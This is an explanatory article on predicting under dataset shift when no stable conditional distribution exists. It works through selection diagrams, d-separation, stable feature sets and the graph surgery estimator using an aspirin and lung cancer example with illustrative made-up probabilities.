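# Interventional and counterfactual predictors when no stable conditional distribution exists

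## Prediction when one part of the data-generating process changes

The usual way of fitting and testing a predictive model assumes that the past records it is trained on and the new cases it is applied to come from the same probability distribution. Often they do not, for example because the model is used at a different hospital or because the original hospital has changed. Statisticians call this mismatch dataset shift. A routine test will not reveal it, because developers usually set aside part of a single dataset for testing, and that part shares the peculiarities of the rest.

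One hospital model used laboratory data from 2011 to 2013. It did well on data from 2014 but deteriorated on data from 2015, when the ordering patterns for laboratory tests changed. These patterns can change without any change in disease. Clinicians order a test when something about a patient worries them, so the presence of a result in the record carries information about how ill the patient is, beyond the result's value. How much information it carries depends on the ward's ordering habits. A model that learns these habits along with the physiology will look accurate while the habits last, which can be long enough to pass a test on data from a later year.

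Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking clinical prediction*, measured the decay over a longer span. They took MIMIC, a public hospital dataset with randomly shifted calendar dates, and added the year in which each patient received care. The AUC of a model that predicted death from standard features fell by 0.3 on data from ten years later. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, so a loss of 0.3 is more than half of the largest possible advantage over chance. The loss reflects ten years of changes in hospital practice, and the figure does not separate their effects.

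Caruana and colleagues (2015) describe a model that predicted death from pneumonia using data on hospitalised patients. It learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, because the hospital's admission policy tended to send them straight to intensive care, where they did better. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, point out that such a model was intended for triage, which means deciding whom to admit. It would have rated asthmatic patients as safe before they had been through the admission policy. The two settings differ only in who gets intensive care, but the model's predictions depend on that part of the process.

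If developers have data from the new setting, they can reweight the training data to resemble it. Often they have none, because a diagnostic tool may be used in hospitals that nobody had in mind when it was built. *Counterfactual Normalization* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2018) describes a proactive alternative, in which the developer identifies in advance which parts of the process may change and builds a predictor that does not depend on them. This requires representing the parts of the process separately, which can be done with a causal graph.

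### The aspirin example

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, introduce their method with a small diagnostic problem. A tool is to predict whether a patient has lung cancer (the *target*, T) from whether the patient takes aspirin (A) and has chest pain (C). Lung cancer causes chest pain, which aspirin relieves. Smoking (K) raises the risk of both lung cancer and heart disease, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of the heart disease risk. The records do not show who smokes. Each hospital is an *environment*, a setting with its own distribution of data, and hospitals differ in how they prescribe aspirin.

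A *causal graph* for this problem has one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect: K → T, K → A, T → C and A → C. No chain of arrows leads back to its starting node. Missing arrows are also assumptions about cause and effect. Leaving out A → T means assuming that aspirin has no effect on lung cancer, and if that assumption is false, any conclusion derived from the graph may be false too.

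Smoking, which was not recorded, is a *hidden common cause* (a confounder) of aspirin use and cancer. It affects both, so they are associated in the data even though neither affects the other. Authors in this field often replace the hidden variable in the diagram with a two-headed arrow, T ↔ A.

The *mechanism* of a variable is the process that sets it given its direct causes. For aspirin this is P(A | K), the prescribing policy. For chest pain it is P(C | T, A), which is a matter of physiology and pharmacology. Multiplying the mechanisms together gives the distribution of all the variables:

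P(K, T, A, C) = P(K) · P(T | K) · P(A | K) · P(C | T, A)

Any joint distribution can be factorised in many ways. The causal factorisation is special because we assume that each of its factors can change while the others stay the same. For example, a hospital that rewrites its prescribing guidelines changes P(A | K) but not the effect of aspirin on pain. If we instead factorise the same distribution into P(A), P(C | A) and P(T | A, C), a new guideline may change several factors at once. A conventional model estimates one of these factors, P(T | A, C).

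To record which mechanisms may change, we add a node S to the graph and draw an arrow from it to each variable those mechanisms determine. Pearl and Bareinboim introduced the resulting graph in 2011 as a *selection diagram*. In the aspirin example, the only added arrow is S → A, so P(A | K), the hospital's policy for giving aspirin, may differ between environments by any amount. Aspirin use is then a *mutable variable*. S acts as a label for the hospital a patient came from, rather than a quantity measured in the patient.

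Missing arrows are also fairly strong assumptions. Drawing an arrow from S only to A means assuming that the share of smokers and the risk of cancer among smokers are the same in all hospitals. A modeller would doubt that the share of smokers is the same. The selection diagram usually comes from the modeller's knowledge of the field, and the guarantees in this literature cover only the changes the modeller included in it.

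Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria simulate this graph with continuous variables. The example here uses only 0 or 1 for each variable to keep the arithmetic easy to follow, and the probabilities in the table are made up. The training data come from the source hospital, and the tool is used at the target hospital.

| Probability | Source hospital | Target hospital |
|---|---|---|
| A patient smokes (K=1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
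| Lung cancer (T=1), smokers | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Lung cancer (T=1), non-smokers | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Aspirin (A=1), smokers | **0.8** | **0.2** |
| Aspirin (A=1), non-smokers | **0.2** | **0.8** |
| Chest pain (C=1), cancer and no aspirin | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chest pain (C=1), cancer and aspirin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chest pain (C=1), no cancer and no aspirin | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chest pain (C=1), no cancer but aspirin | 0.1 | 0.1 |

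The reversal of the prescribing policy is extreme, though the selection diagram allows it. It is also hard to detect by monitoring the variables one at a time. In both hospitals, half of all patients take aspirin and a quarter have lung cancer, and the share with chest pain rises only from 31.6% to 33.4%.

### Open and blocked paths

The paths in the graph show which associations in the data depend on the prescribing policy. A path is any route between two variables along the arrows, whichever way the arrows point. A path is *open* (or active) if it carries statistical association and *blocked* otherwise. Whether a path is open depends on its shape and on which variables one *conditions* on, or holds at a known value. A predictor conditions on its input features because it estimates how likely the target is among patients who share those values.

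In A ← K → T, K is a common cause of A and T, and the path between them is open as long as K is unknown. In the source hospital, 80% of aspirin takers and 20% of other patients smoke. The cancer rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34 among aspirin takers and 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16 among the rest, so aspirin predicts cancer without causing it. If the records showed smoking, conditioning on it would block the path and the association would vanish, because a smoker's risk is 0.4 and a nonsmoker's is 0.1 with or without aspirin. The same rule holds for a chain such as K → A → C, where K influences C through A.

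Paths on which two arrows meet head to head follow the opposite rule, and newcomers usually find this part strange. In T → C ← A, chest pain is a common effect of cancer and aspirin (a *collider*). Consider non-smokers only, so that smoking plays no role. Their risk of cancer is 10% whether or not they take aspirin, and the path through C is blocked. Now look at just those non-smokers who have chest pain. Without aspirin, the chance that such a patient has cancer is

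0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25

and with aspirin it is

0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.36.

So aspirin now helps predict cancer, though it didn't before. Aspirin relieves most minor pain, so pain that persists despite it is more likely to have a serious cause. Conditioning on a common effect opens the path between its causes because, once the effect is known, information about one cause changes how much the other is needed to explain it. Conditioning on a variable downstream of the common effect does the same, usually more weakly. This complete set of rules is called *d-separation*.

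The path through chest pain carries medical information. It depends on P(C | T, A), which no hospital's policy affects, and a good diagnostic tool should use it. The problem comes from another path with a head-to-head meeting, T ← K → A ← S, which Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria trace. Aspirin use is a common effect of smoking and the hospital's policy. If the patient's aspirin use and chest pain are both unknown, the path is blocked and knowing the hospital doesn't help predict cancer, since the risk is 25% in both. If the patient is known to take aspirin, the risk is 34% in the source hospital, where such a patient probably smokes, and 16% in the target hospital, where 80% of aspirin takers are non-smokers. Conditioning on aspirin has opened the path from S to T. Because chest pain is an effect of aspirin, conditioning on chest pain alone also opens it.

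### What "stable" means

A distribution is *stable* if it is the same in every environment that the selection diagram allows. For a predictor that uses a set of features Z, the condition reads

P(T | Z) = P(T | Z, S).

The condition is that, once the features Z are known, the name of the hospital adds no information about the target T. It holds if no path from S to T in the graph is open given Z. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria give a test that looks equivalent. They mark each arrow that may change as unstable, and prove that P(T | Z) is stable if the target's own mechanism does not change and no open path between Z and T contains an unstable arrow.

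In the aspirin example, P(T | A) is unstable, at 34% in one hospital and 16% in the other, while P(T) is stable at 25%. If the hospitals had recorded smoking, P(T | K, A, C) would also be stable, and the figures of 25% and 36% for non-smokers with chest pain would be right in both hospitals. Similarly, if the pneumonia data recorded who went to intensive care, a model could condition on that record, and its predictions would no longer depend on the admission policy. A changing mechanism is therefore a serious obstacle only when the variable that would block the path is hidden.

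Prediction rules can be stable, as well as distributions. A rule is stable if no environment requires a different version of it, even if the rule is inaccurate or makes more errors in some environments than in others. Telling every patient that their risk of cancer is 25% is stable, but it doesn't help a doctor decide whom to send for a scan. A rule can also assign the same prediction to the same features in all hospitals and still do worse in a hospital with a larger share of difficult cases.

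### Setting a variable from outside

Conditioning on A=1 selects the patients who happen to take aspirin, and they differ from other patients in ways that reflect why they take it. We can instead ask what would happen if somebody gave aspirin to everyone, whether or not they smoke. Judea Pearl writes this intervention as do(A=1), and the resulting distribution is called an *interventional distribution*.

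On the graph, do(A=1) deletes every arrow that points into A and keeps all the others. Aspirin no longer depends on smoking or on the hospital, and it still relieves pain. In the formula for the joint distribution, the factor P(A | K) drops out and A takes the value 1 wherever it appears in the remaining factors:

P(K, T, C | do(A=1)) = P(K) · P(T | K) · P(C | T, A=1)

Therefore, P(T=1 | do(A=1)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25, compared with P(T=1 | A=1) = 0.34 in the source hospital. The difference is the part of the association that came through smoking. The intervention also deletes the arrow from S, so the interventional distribution is the same in the target hospital.

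The intervention is hypothetical and only removes one mechanism from a calculation, so nobody has to hand out aspirin. However, the formula contains K, which is missing from the records. In some graphs, one can rewrite an interventional distribution using only observed variables, which makes it *identifiable*. In others, no amount of data on the observed variables will determine its value.

### Asking about a single patient

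An interventional distribution describes a population. A *counterfactual* concerns one patient whose facts are already known: this patient takes aspirin and has no chest pain, so would there be pain without the aspirin? To answer, one needs more than the probabilities in the table. One needs a *structural equation*, which gives the variable as an exact function of its direct causes and of a noise term U that stands for everything else about the patient:

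C = f(T, A, U)

One such equation that fits the table uses a number U between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The patient has chest pain whenever U is below the probability that the table gives for that patient's T and A. A patient with cancer therefore has pain with aspirin if U is below 0.5, and without aspirin if U is below 0.9. If a patient with cancer takes aspirin and has no pain, U must lie between 0.5 and 1. To compute the counterfactual, we change aspirin to 0 but keep the patient's U, so that the result is about this patient and not about cancer patients in general. The equation then gives pain for every U below 0.9, which covers four fifths of the possible range, so the probability that this patient would be in pain without aspirin is 0.8.

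The answer depends on the equation, which the table does not determine. Suppose each patient had two independent noise terms, one affecting pain with aspirin and the other affecting pain without it. The probabilities in the table could all stay the same, but the absence of pain under aspirin would no longer be evidence about the patient's pain without it, and the counterfactual probability would be 0.9. No data on C, T and A can distinguish the two versions of the equation, even data from a randomised trial of aspirin, because no patient is seen both with and without the drug at the same moment.

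Subbaswamy and Saria avoid this problem by assuming that the effects of the different causes add up. In their example, meningitis can make blood pressure drop dangerously low. Beta blockers also lower it, and doctors prescribe them to patients with heart disease, who are often smokers. If the drug lowers blood pressure by, say, 15 points and a treated patient's reading is 95, the reading without treatment would have been 110, whatever else was affecting that patient's blood pressure. The corrected reading still includes the effect of meningitis but not that of the drug.

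### Three ways to predict

We can use these tools to state the options for someone who must build the diagnostic tool before knowing the prescribing policy of the hospital that will use it.

The most familiar approach is to condition on fewer features. One looks for a set of features Z for which P(T | Z) is stable and discards the rest, which Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria call *graph pruning*. This requires no hypothetical interventions or structural equations, but it is useful only if some stable set predicts T well enough.

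One can also keep the features and predict as if the mutable variables had been set from outside. In the aspirin example, this means replacing P(T | C, A) with P(T | C, do(A)), with A set to the patient's actual value. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria's *graph surgery estimator* is based on this idea and requires the interventional distribution to be identifiable.

*Counterfactual normalization* corrects the features themselves, replacing the recorded blood pressure or chest pain with the value it would have had without the treatment, and predicts from the corrected values. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria rank conditioning, interventions and counterfactuals by how precisely they can remove unstable relationships from the causal graph. Conditioning can only block whole paths, and may block stable ones along with unstable ones. An intervention deletes all the arrows into a variable, while a counterfactual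 can delete a single arrow and keep the rest. This greater precision requires more knowledge. For example, to correct a patient's chest pain for aspirin, one has to know how aspirin affected that patient's pain.

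## Why conditioning on observed features can fail

Conditioning on a stable set of features requires less of the modeller than the other two approaches, and it works well when a good set exists. Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues give an example in *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions* (2017). Three blood measurements in mice form a causal chain, X1 → X2 → X3. The task is to predict X2 in mice that have received a drug, using complete data only from untreated mice. The drug acts directly on X1 and X3 but not on X2.

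In untreated mice, X3 predicts X2 better than X1 does, because the link between X1 and X2 is noisier. Ordinary feature selection would therefore choose X3. But the drug changes how X3 depends on X2, so in treated mice predictions from X3 can be wrong by any amount. The relation between X1 and X2 is the same in both groups. If S indicates whether a mouse was treated, conditioning on X1 blocks the path S → X1 → X2, and the path S → X3 ← X2 is blocked as long as X3 is left out of the model.

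In a simulated example from *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025), a classifier that relied on an unstable feature had error rates of 1% and 4% in two training environments and 49% in a new one. A classifier that used only the direct causes of the target had an error rate of 20% in all three.

### Finding and fitting a stable set

Once we have a stable set Z, we can fit the predictor by pooling the data from all training environments and using any supervised learning method.

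We can also look for Z without drawing a causal graph. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015), Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues regress the target on every subset of the features and test whether the errors have the same distribution in each training environment. Among the subsets that pass, they keep the one that predicts best on validation data. The search took about 1.6 seconds with ten features. Thirty features have too many subsets to try, so they switch to a greedy search that changes the set step by step.

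If the target's own mechanism does not change and there are no hidden common causes, the direct causes of the target always form a stable set. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger stable set, which is the single best one under the same conditions. It contains every feature except the mutable effects of the target and anything downstream of them. With hidden common causes, there may be no single best set. The candidates are then the stable sets to which no further feature can be added, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of features.

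A test on training data can only compare the training environments with each other, but the predictor has to work in a new one. More data cannot remove this limit. If every training hospital prescribes aspirin in the same way, a model that uses aspirin passes the test. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge that stability in the new environment is an untestable assumption, and they doubt that anyone can prove much about unseen environments without making a similar one.

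### The case for optimality

Suppose we do have a stable set Z. The natural predictor is the average of the target given those features,

f_Z(x) = E[T | Z = z],

where x stands for all of a patient's features and z for those in Z. If the target takes the values 0 and 1, this average is the probability that T=1. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove (their Theorem 4) that f_Z has the lowest worst-case risk of all continuous functions f of the features, when we measure risk by squared error:

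f_Z minimises max E_P[(T − f(X))²], with the maximum over all P in the family 𝒫.

The family 𝒫 contains every joint distribution of features and target that has the same P(T | Z) as the training data and meets a technical condition, which for continuous variables amounts to having an ordinary density. Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, because no single distribution need attain it. If an adversary sees the predictor before choosing the environment from 𝒫, no predictor that uses the other features can do better than the best one that ignores them.

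To prove this, let Q be any environment in the family, and let P be an environment in which Z and T have the same joint distribution as in Q but all other features are independent of both. P also belongs to the family, because P(T | Z) is the same as in Q. In P, the other features carry no information about T, so no predictor has a lower error than f_Z. Since f_Z doesn't use those features, its error is the same in P as in Q. Any other predictor therefore has an error in P at least as large as the error of f_Z in Q. This holds for every Q in the family, so no predictor has a lower worst-case error than f_Z.

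The stable predictor can also outperform a regression on all features when the new environment is not chosen adversarially. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse a linear model in which one feature is an effect of the target, and the strength of that effect varies at random between environments. If the strengths average zero, the stable predictor's expected error in a new environment is never higher than that of the regression. If the average is not zero, the stable predictor still has lower expected error once the strengths vary enough.

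How useful the theorem is for a given problem depends on whether the adversary's options are realistic. In the aspirin example the empty set is stable, so the theorem applies with Z empty, and the best prediction is 0.25 for every patient. But 𝒫 then contains every distribution in which a quarter of patients have cancer. The proof uses one from a hospital where chest pain is unrelated to cancer. The selection diagram holds P(C | T, A) fixed, which rules out such a hospital. Among the hospitals the diagram allows, a predictor that uses chest pain might have a lower worst-case risk than the constant 0.25, but the theorem does not settle whether one does. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, note that this kind of construction is generally unavailable for interventional distributions that do not reduce to conditional ones.

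### The aspirin graph: only the base rate is stable

Smoking is missing from the records, so the possible features are aspirin (A) and chest pain (C), which gives four sets to check. Two paths connect S to T. One goes through smoking, S → A ← K → T, and the other through chest pain, S → A → C ← T. The last two columns of the table give the probability of cancer for a patient who has the features listed in that row.

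| Features in the model | Path through smoking | Path through chest pain | Source hospital | Target hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | blocked | blocked | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Aspirin | open | blocked | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Chest pain | open | open | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Aspirin and chest pain | open | blocked | 0.72 | 0.49 |

Conditioning on either aspirin or chest pain opens the path through smoking. Conditioning on chest pain also opens the path through chest pain, unless the model conditions on aspirin too, which blocks that path at aspirin. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria conclude that the only stable conditioning set is the empty set.

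The figures in the last row follow from Bayes' rule. For a patient who takes aspirin and has chest pain, the probability of cancer in the source hospital is

0.34 × 0.5 / (0.34 × 0.5 + 0.66 × 0.1) ≈ 0.72

and in the target hospital it is

0.16 × 0.5 / (0.16 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.1) ≈ 0.49.

The probabilities of pain, 0.5 with cancer and 0.1 without, are the same in both lines, so pain multiplies the odds of cancer among aspirin takers by five in either hospital. The hospitals differ only in the cancer rate among aspirin takers before we consider pain, which depends on who gets the prescriptions. Cancer is equally common in both hospitals, and cancer and aspirin affect pain in the same way.

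A model trained in the source hospital would therefore overstate this patient's risk by almost half. It would also understate the risk for a patient who has chest pain and does not take aspirin, which is 0.36 in the source hospital and 0.61 in the target hospital. If the target hospital used the model to decide which patients with chest pain to scan first, it would wrongly put the aspirin takers ahead of the others.

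The stable alternative is to predict 0.25 for everyone. This avoids the reversal, but it ignores pain, which is evidence of cancer in every hospital that the diagram allows. No choice of features both keeps that evidence and removes the influence of the prescribing policy.

The same problem arises in diagnosis. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria consider a model that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and features of the image's style, such as its colouring, orientation and any text on it. Each hospital department has its own style, and the records do not show which department took the image. Conditioning on either the X-ray or its style opens a path through the department, so again only the base rate is stable.

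### When the target's own mechanism changes

Suppose instead that hospitals differ in how likely their patients are to develop lung cancer, for reasons nobody recorded. The selection diagram now has an arrow S → T. Conditioning on features cannot block this path because there is no variable between its endpoints. Every feature set is therefore unstable, even the empty set.

For example, if the cancer risks in the source hospital doubled, to 0.8 for smokers and 0.2 for non-smokers, the base rate would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. With the prescribing policy unchanged, the risk for a patient with aspirin and chest pain would rise from 0.72 to 0.91. Recording who smokes would not restore stability, because the risk among smokers would have changed too.

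Methods that search for stable sets generally assume that this case does not occur. Magliacane and colleagues call the assumption strong, but argue that some such assumption seems necessary, since there is little to base a prediction on without any information about how the target arises in the new environment. They consider it reasonable in some experiments. For instance, knocking out a single gene should directly affect only that gene's expression, so one can still hope to predict the expression of the others.

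The assumption is also easier to defend when the data include more of the relevant variables. If lung cancer is more common around one hospital because of asbestos, and the records include each patient's exposure, we can draw the arrow from S to exposure instead of to cancer. Conditioning on exposure then blocks the path from S to cancer.

In the aspirin example, a change in cancer risk does not affect P(C | T, A). We can still build a stable predictor from that mechanism, but it will not be a conditional distribution of the form P(T | Z).

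### The front-door graph

A set can fail to exist even when the target's mechanism is the same everywhere. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria show this with the *front-door graph*, which is well known in causal inference. It has the chain S → M → Z → T and a hidden common cause of M and T. (Z is the usual name for the third variable in this chain. In this graph it stands for a single variable and not for a set of features.)

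In a medical example of the graph, M is the dose of a drug, Z is its level in the patient's blood, and T is recovery. Hospitals have different dosing policies. Doctors give higher doses to patients who look more ill, and the severity of the illness also affects recovery, but nobody records it. For the graph to apply, the dose must affect recovery only through the blood level, and severity must affect the blood level only through the dose.

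Two paths again lead from S to T. One is the chain through the blood level, and the other is S → M ← severity → T. If the model uses no features, the chain is open. The drug affects recovery, so a hospital that prescribes higher doses will have a different recovery rate.

Conditioning on the dose blocks the chain but opens the path through severity, because a high dose is a sign of severe illness, and how strong a sign depends on the hospital's policy. Conditioning on the blood level also blocks the chain and opens the path through severity, because the blood level is an effect of the dose and so carries some of the same information. Conditioning on both features does the same. Using neither leaves the chain open, so none of the four possible feature sets is stable. The interventional distribution is nevertheless identifiable in this graph.

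The phrase "no stable conditional" can therefore mean that the only stable conditional uses no features, as in the aspirin graph, or that none exists, as in the front-door graph and whenever the target is mutable. The distinction matters for software that predicts the training average when it finds no stable set of features. In the aspirin graph that average is stable but uninformative, whereas in the other two cases it changes between environments, as it did in one of Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria's simulations.

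Whether the base rate counts as a solution also matters for the same paper's claim that graph surgery solves strictly more problems than graph pruning. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria support this claim with the aspirin graph, where pruning fails only in the sense that it finds no *non-empty* set. If the base rate counts, the aspirin graph does not establish the claim, but the front-door graph does.

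### Recording the missing variable

One could blame the records, since P(T | K, A, C) would be stable if they included smoking. For a patient on aspirin with chest pain, the risk would be 0.77 for a smoker and 0.36 for a non-smoker in both hospitals. The figures of 0.72 and 0.49 are averages of these two risks, weighted by the share of smokers among such patients, which is 88% in the source hospital and 32% in the target hospital.

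Where this reply applies, the resulting predictor is stable, uses every feature and distinguishes between patients who looked the same in the original records. The reply also works for the front-door graph, where a model could condition on severity and the blood level, but not when the target's own mechanism changes.

However, it requires both the hospital that supplied the training data and the hospitals that will use the tool to record smoking accurately for every patient. Suppose the record is wrong for one patient in ten, at random. For a patient on aspirin who has chest pain and is recorded as a smoker, the risk is then 0.76 in the source hospital and 0.69 in the target hospital. The gap is smaller than before but remains because conditioning on an imperfect record of smoking only partly blocks the path.

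Some hidden variables are much harder to record than smoking. A doctor who orders a test because a patient looks unwell may not be able to say what prompted the decision, and the reason would be hard to capture on a form.

The value also has to be available when the model makes its prediction. A record of intensive care would have made the pneumonia model stable, but no such record exists at triage, which comes before admission. A doctor could enter an assumed value, such as no intensive care, but would then be asking what would happen to the patient under that intervention.

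## Predicting with an interventional distribution: the graph surgery estimator

For each patient, Subbaswamy and colleagues imagine an intervention that sets every mutable variable to the value in the patient's record. They then predict the target from its distribution under that intervention.

The graph surgery estimator sets a variable to the value it already has, which leaves the record unchanged but changes what we can infer from it. In the aspirin example, taking aspirin would no longer be a sign of smoking. It would still relieve pain, so we would still need to know whether the patient took it to judge how serious the chest pain is. The estimator therefore uses aspirin to interpret the pain, but not as a sign of smoking.

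### Why the prediction is stable

Subbaswamy and colleagues' Proposition 1 implies that this predictor is stable. Let M be the set of mutable variables, X any set of observed variables that contains M, and Y any set of observed variables outside X. Then P(Y | do(X)) is stable.

The proof is short. By definition, arrows out of S point only to the mutable variables M. The intervention do(X) deletes every arrow into X, and X contains M, so it deletes every arrow out of S. No arrows point to S either, so the intervention disconnects S from the rest of the graph. The distribution of Y under the intervention therefore cannot depend on the environment.

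The result still holds if we condition on further features Z after the intervention, because P(T | Z, do(X)) is the ratio of P(T, Z | do(X)) to P(Z | do(X)), and both of these are stable. Conditioning on chest pain made the distribution unstable earlier because it opened a path from S to T through smoking, but the intervention removes that path.

The proof assumes that setting variables in the equations has the same effect as deleting arrows in the drawing. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) proves this for any model without causal loops. A variable that we set to a constant no longer depends on anything, so it loses all its incoming arrows. The other variables keep their mechanisms and therefore their incoming arrows. The same arrows disappear whatever values we choose, so the argument covers patients with and without aspirin.

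Proposition 1 does not establish whether we can compute the distribution from the available records. Like the other guarantees, it covers only the changes shown in the diagram.

### The patient with aspirin and chest pain

In the aspirin graph, we can compute the interventional distribution even though nobody recorded smoking. Deleting the prescribing policy from the joint distribution left

P(K, T, C | do(A=a)) = P(K) · P(T | K) · P(C | T, A=a).

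To remove smoking, we add up the expression over both values of K. Only the first two factors contain K, and their product adds up to P(T), the overall rate of lung cancer:

P(T, C | do(A=a)) = P(T) · P(C | T, A=a).

Dividing by the sum over both values of T gives the prediction, so P(T | C, do(A=a)) is proportional to P(T) · P(C | T, A=a). For a patient who takes aspirin and has chest pain, the risk of cancer is

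0.25 × 0.5 / (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.125 / 0.2 = 0.625.

All the numbers in this calculation are the same in the source and target hospitals, so a developer with data from either would get 0.625. The table compares the predictions for all four kinds of patient with the true frequency of cancer in each hospital.

| Patient | Graph surgery estimator | True frequency, source hospital | True frequency, target hospital |
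|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin, chest pain | 0.625 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| No aspirin, chest pain | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Aspirin, no chest pain | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| No aspirin, no chest pain | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The stable prediction matches the true frequency in neither hospital. It would match in a hospital that gave aspirin to smokers and non-smokers at the same rate, whatever that rate was. Aspirin would not be associated with cancer there, so 25% of aspirin takers would have cancer, rising to 62.5% among those with chest pain. The selection diagram allows such a hospital, even if none has been observed.

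Comparing the average predicted risk with the true rate would not reveal these errors, because those for aspirin takers and for other patients nearly cancel out. The average predicted risk is 24.6% in the source hospital and 25.4% in the target hospital, and the true rate is 25% in both.

The estimator also does not correct the conventional model's ranking error in the target hospital. Among patients with chest pain, it predicts a higher probability of cancer for aspirin takers than for non-takers (0.625 against 0.50), but in the target hospital aspirin takers have cancer less often (0.49 against 0.61). No stable rule that distinguishes these two groups could rank them correctly in both hospitals, because the correct ranking in one is the reverse of that in the other. The estimator is still closer to the target hospital's frequencies than the conventional model, which predicts 0.72 for aspirin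 takers and 0.36 for non-takers. Unlike the constant prediction of 0.25, it also distinguishes patients with chest pain from those without.

### When the target is mutable

Suppose hospitals also differ in how common lung cancer is. The diagram then has an arrow from S to T, and Proposition 1 requires us to set T from outside along with aspirin. But we cannot predict T if we have set its value ourselves.

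Subbaswamy and colleagues get round this by using only the arrows that leave the target. They set T to each of its possible values in turn and ask how probable the patient's symptoms would be. The relevant distribution is P(C | do(T, A)), which in this graph equals P(C | T, A). They then rescale the answers so that they add up to 1. For the patient with aspirin and chest pain, this gives

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.83.

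Bayes' rule would give the same figure with a flat prior, meaning that cancer and no cancer were equally likely before we considered the symptoms. The prediction is stable because a change in cancer risk does not affect P(C | T, A), so it would stay at 0.83 if the risks doubled as in the earlier example.

However, we should not read this number as the patient's risk. A predictor is *calibrated* if, among patients to whom it gives a risk of 83%, about 83% have the disease. Here, 72% of those patients have it in the source hospital and 49% in the target hospital. Averaged over all patients in the source hospital, the rule predicts a risk of 42%, but the true rate is 25%. The rule would be calibrated in a hospital where lung cancer affected half of the patients who take aspirin and half of those who don't.

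The rule is still useful for ranking patients. A patient's *likelihood ratio* is the probability of their symptoms with cancer divided by the probability of those symptoms without it. It is 5 for chest pain despite aspirin (0.5 / 0.1) and 3 for chest pain without aspirin (0.9 / 0.3). Both versions of the estimator give higher risks to patients with higher likelihood ratios, so they rank patients in the same order and have the same AUC in any given hospital, even though one version's risks are far too high on average.

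A hospital that knows how common the disease is among its own patients can put this information back. It multiplies the odds of cancer before symptoms by the likelihood ratio:

odds after symptoms = likelihood ratio × odds before symptoms.

If 10% of patients have lung cancer, the odds before symptoms are 1 to 9. For the patient who takes aspirin and has chest pain, the odds become 5 to 9, a risk of 36%. With a prevalence of 25%, the same calculation gives 0.625 again.

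For this patient, the share of the hospital's aspirin takers who have cancer is a better starting point than overall prevalence. That share is 34% in the source hospital, which gives a prediction of 0.72, and 16% in the target hospital, which gives 0.49. Both predictions match the true frequencies. But only the likelihood ratio carries over between hospitals without adjustment, so each hospital needs local data on cancer and aspirin to calculate the share, and must update it whenever its prescribing policy changes.

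A flat prior is harder to interpret when the target is a quantity, such as the size of a tumour. A prior that is flat over diameters is not flat over volumes, so the prediction depends on the choice of scale. In the linear model that Subbaswamy and colleagues simulate, chest pain C is w₃T + w₄A plus noise, where w₃ and w₄ are the strengths of the effects of T and A. With a flat prior on T, the prediction is (C − w₄A) / w₃, the value of T that solves the equation without the noise. If the target has a weak effect on pain, w₃ is close to zero, and dividing by it greatly magnifies the noise.

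### How the algorithm searches

A modeller cannot be expected to find the right formula for larger graphs by inspection, so Subbaswamy and colleagues provide a search algorithm that takes a selection diagram and data from the source environment as input.

1. **Remove the hidden variables from the diagram.** Where a chain of arrows passes only through hidden variables, draw a single arrow from its start to its end. Where two observed variables share a hidden cause, join them with a two-headed arrow.
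2. **Find the mutable variables, M.** These are the observed variables that S points at in the new diagram.
3. **List the candidates.** For every subset Z of the remaining features, including the empty set, consider the prediction P(T | Z, do(M)).
4. **Convert each candidate.** The identification routine needs a joint distribution with nothing on the right of the bar except the intervention. For some features in Z, observing a value and setting it give the same prediction, so move these into the intervention. Move the others to the left of the bar, next to T.
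5. **Call the identification routine.** It either returns a formula that contains only distributions of observed variables or reports that no such formula exists.
6. **Rescale and test.** Divide the formula by its sum over T, fit it to the source data, and record its loss (its average error) on source data held back for validation.
7. **Repeat steps 4 to 6 with the target set from outside as well.** If the target is mutable, only this version is available.

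The algorithm returns the candidate with the lowest validation loss, or fails if the identification routine has rejected them all.

The first step can make the target mutable even when cancer is equally common among smokers at every hospital. If hospitals differ in their share of smokers, S also points at the hidden variable K. Smoking affects both aspirin use and cancer, so when we remove K from the diagram, S points at both A and T. The prediction for the patient who takes aspirin and has chest pain then changes from 0.625 to 0.83.

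Step 7 can also help when the target T is not mutable. In one of Subbaswamy and colleagues' graphs, which has a mutable feature X and another feature Y, neither P(T | do(X)) nor P(T | Y, do(X)) is identifiable, but P(Y | do(X, T)) is. The algorithm can then predict with a flat prior instead of failing.

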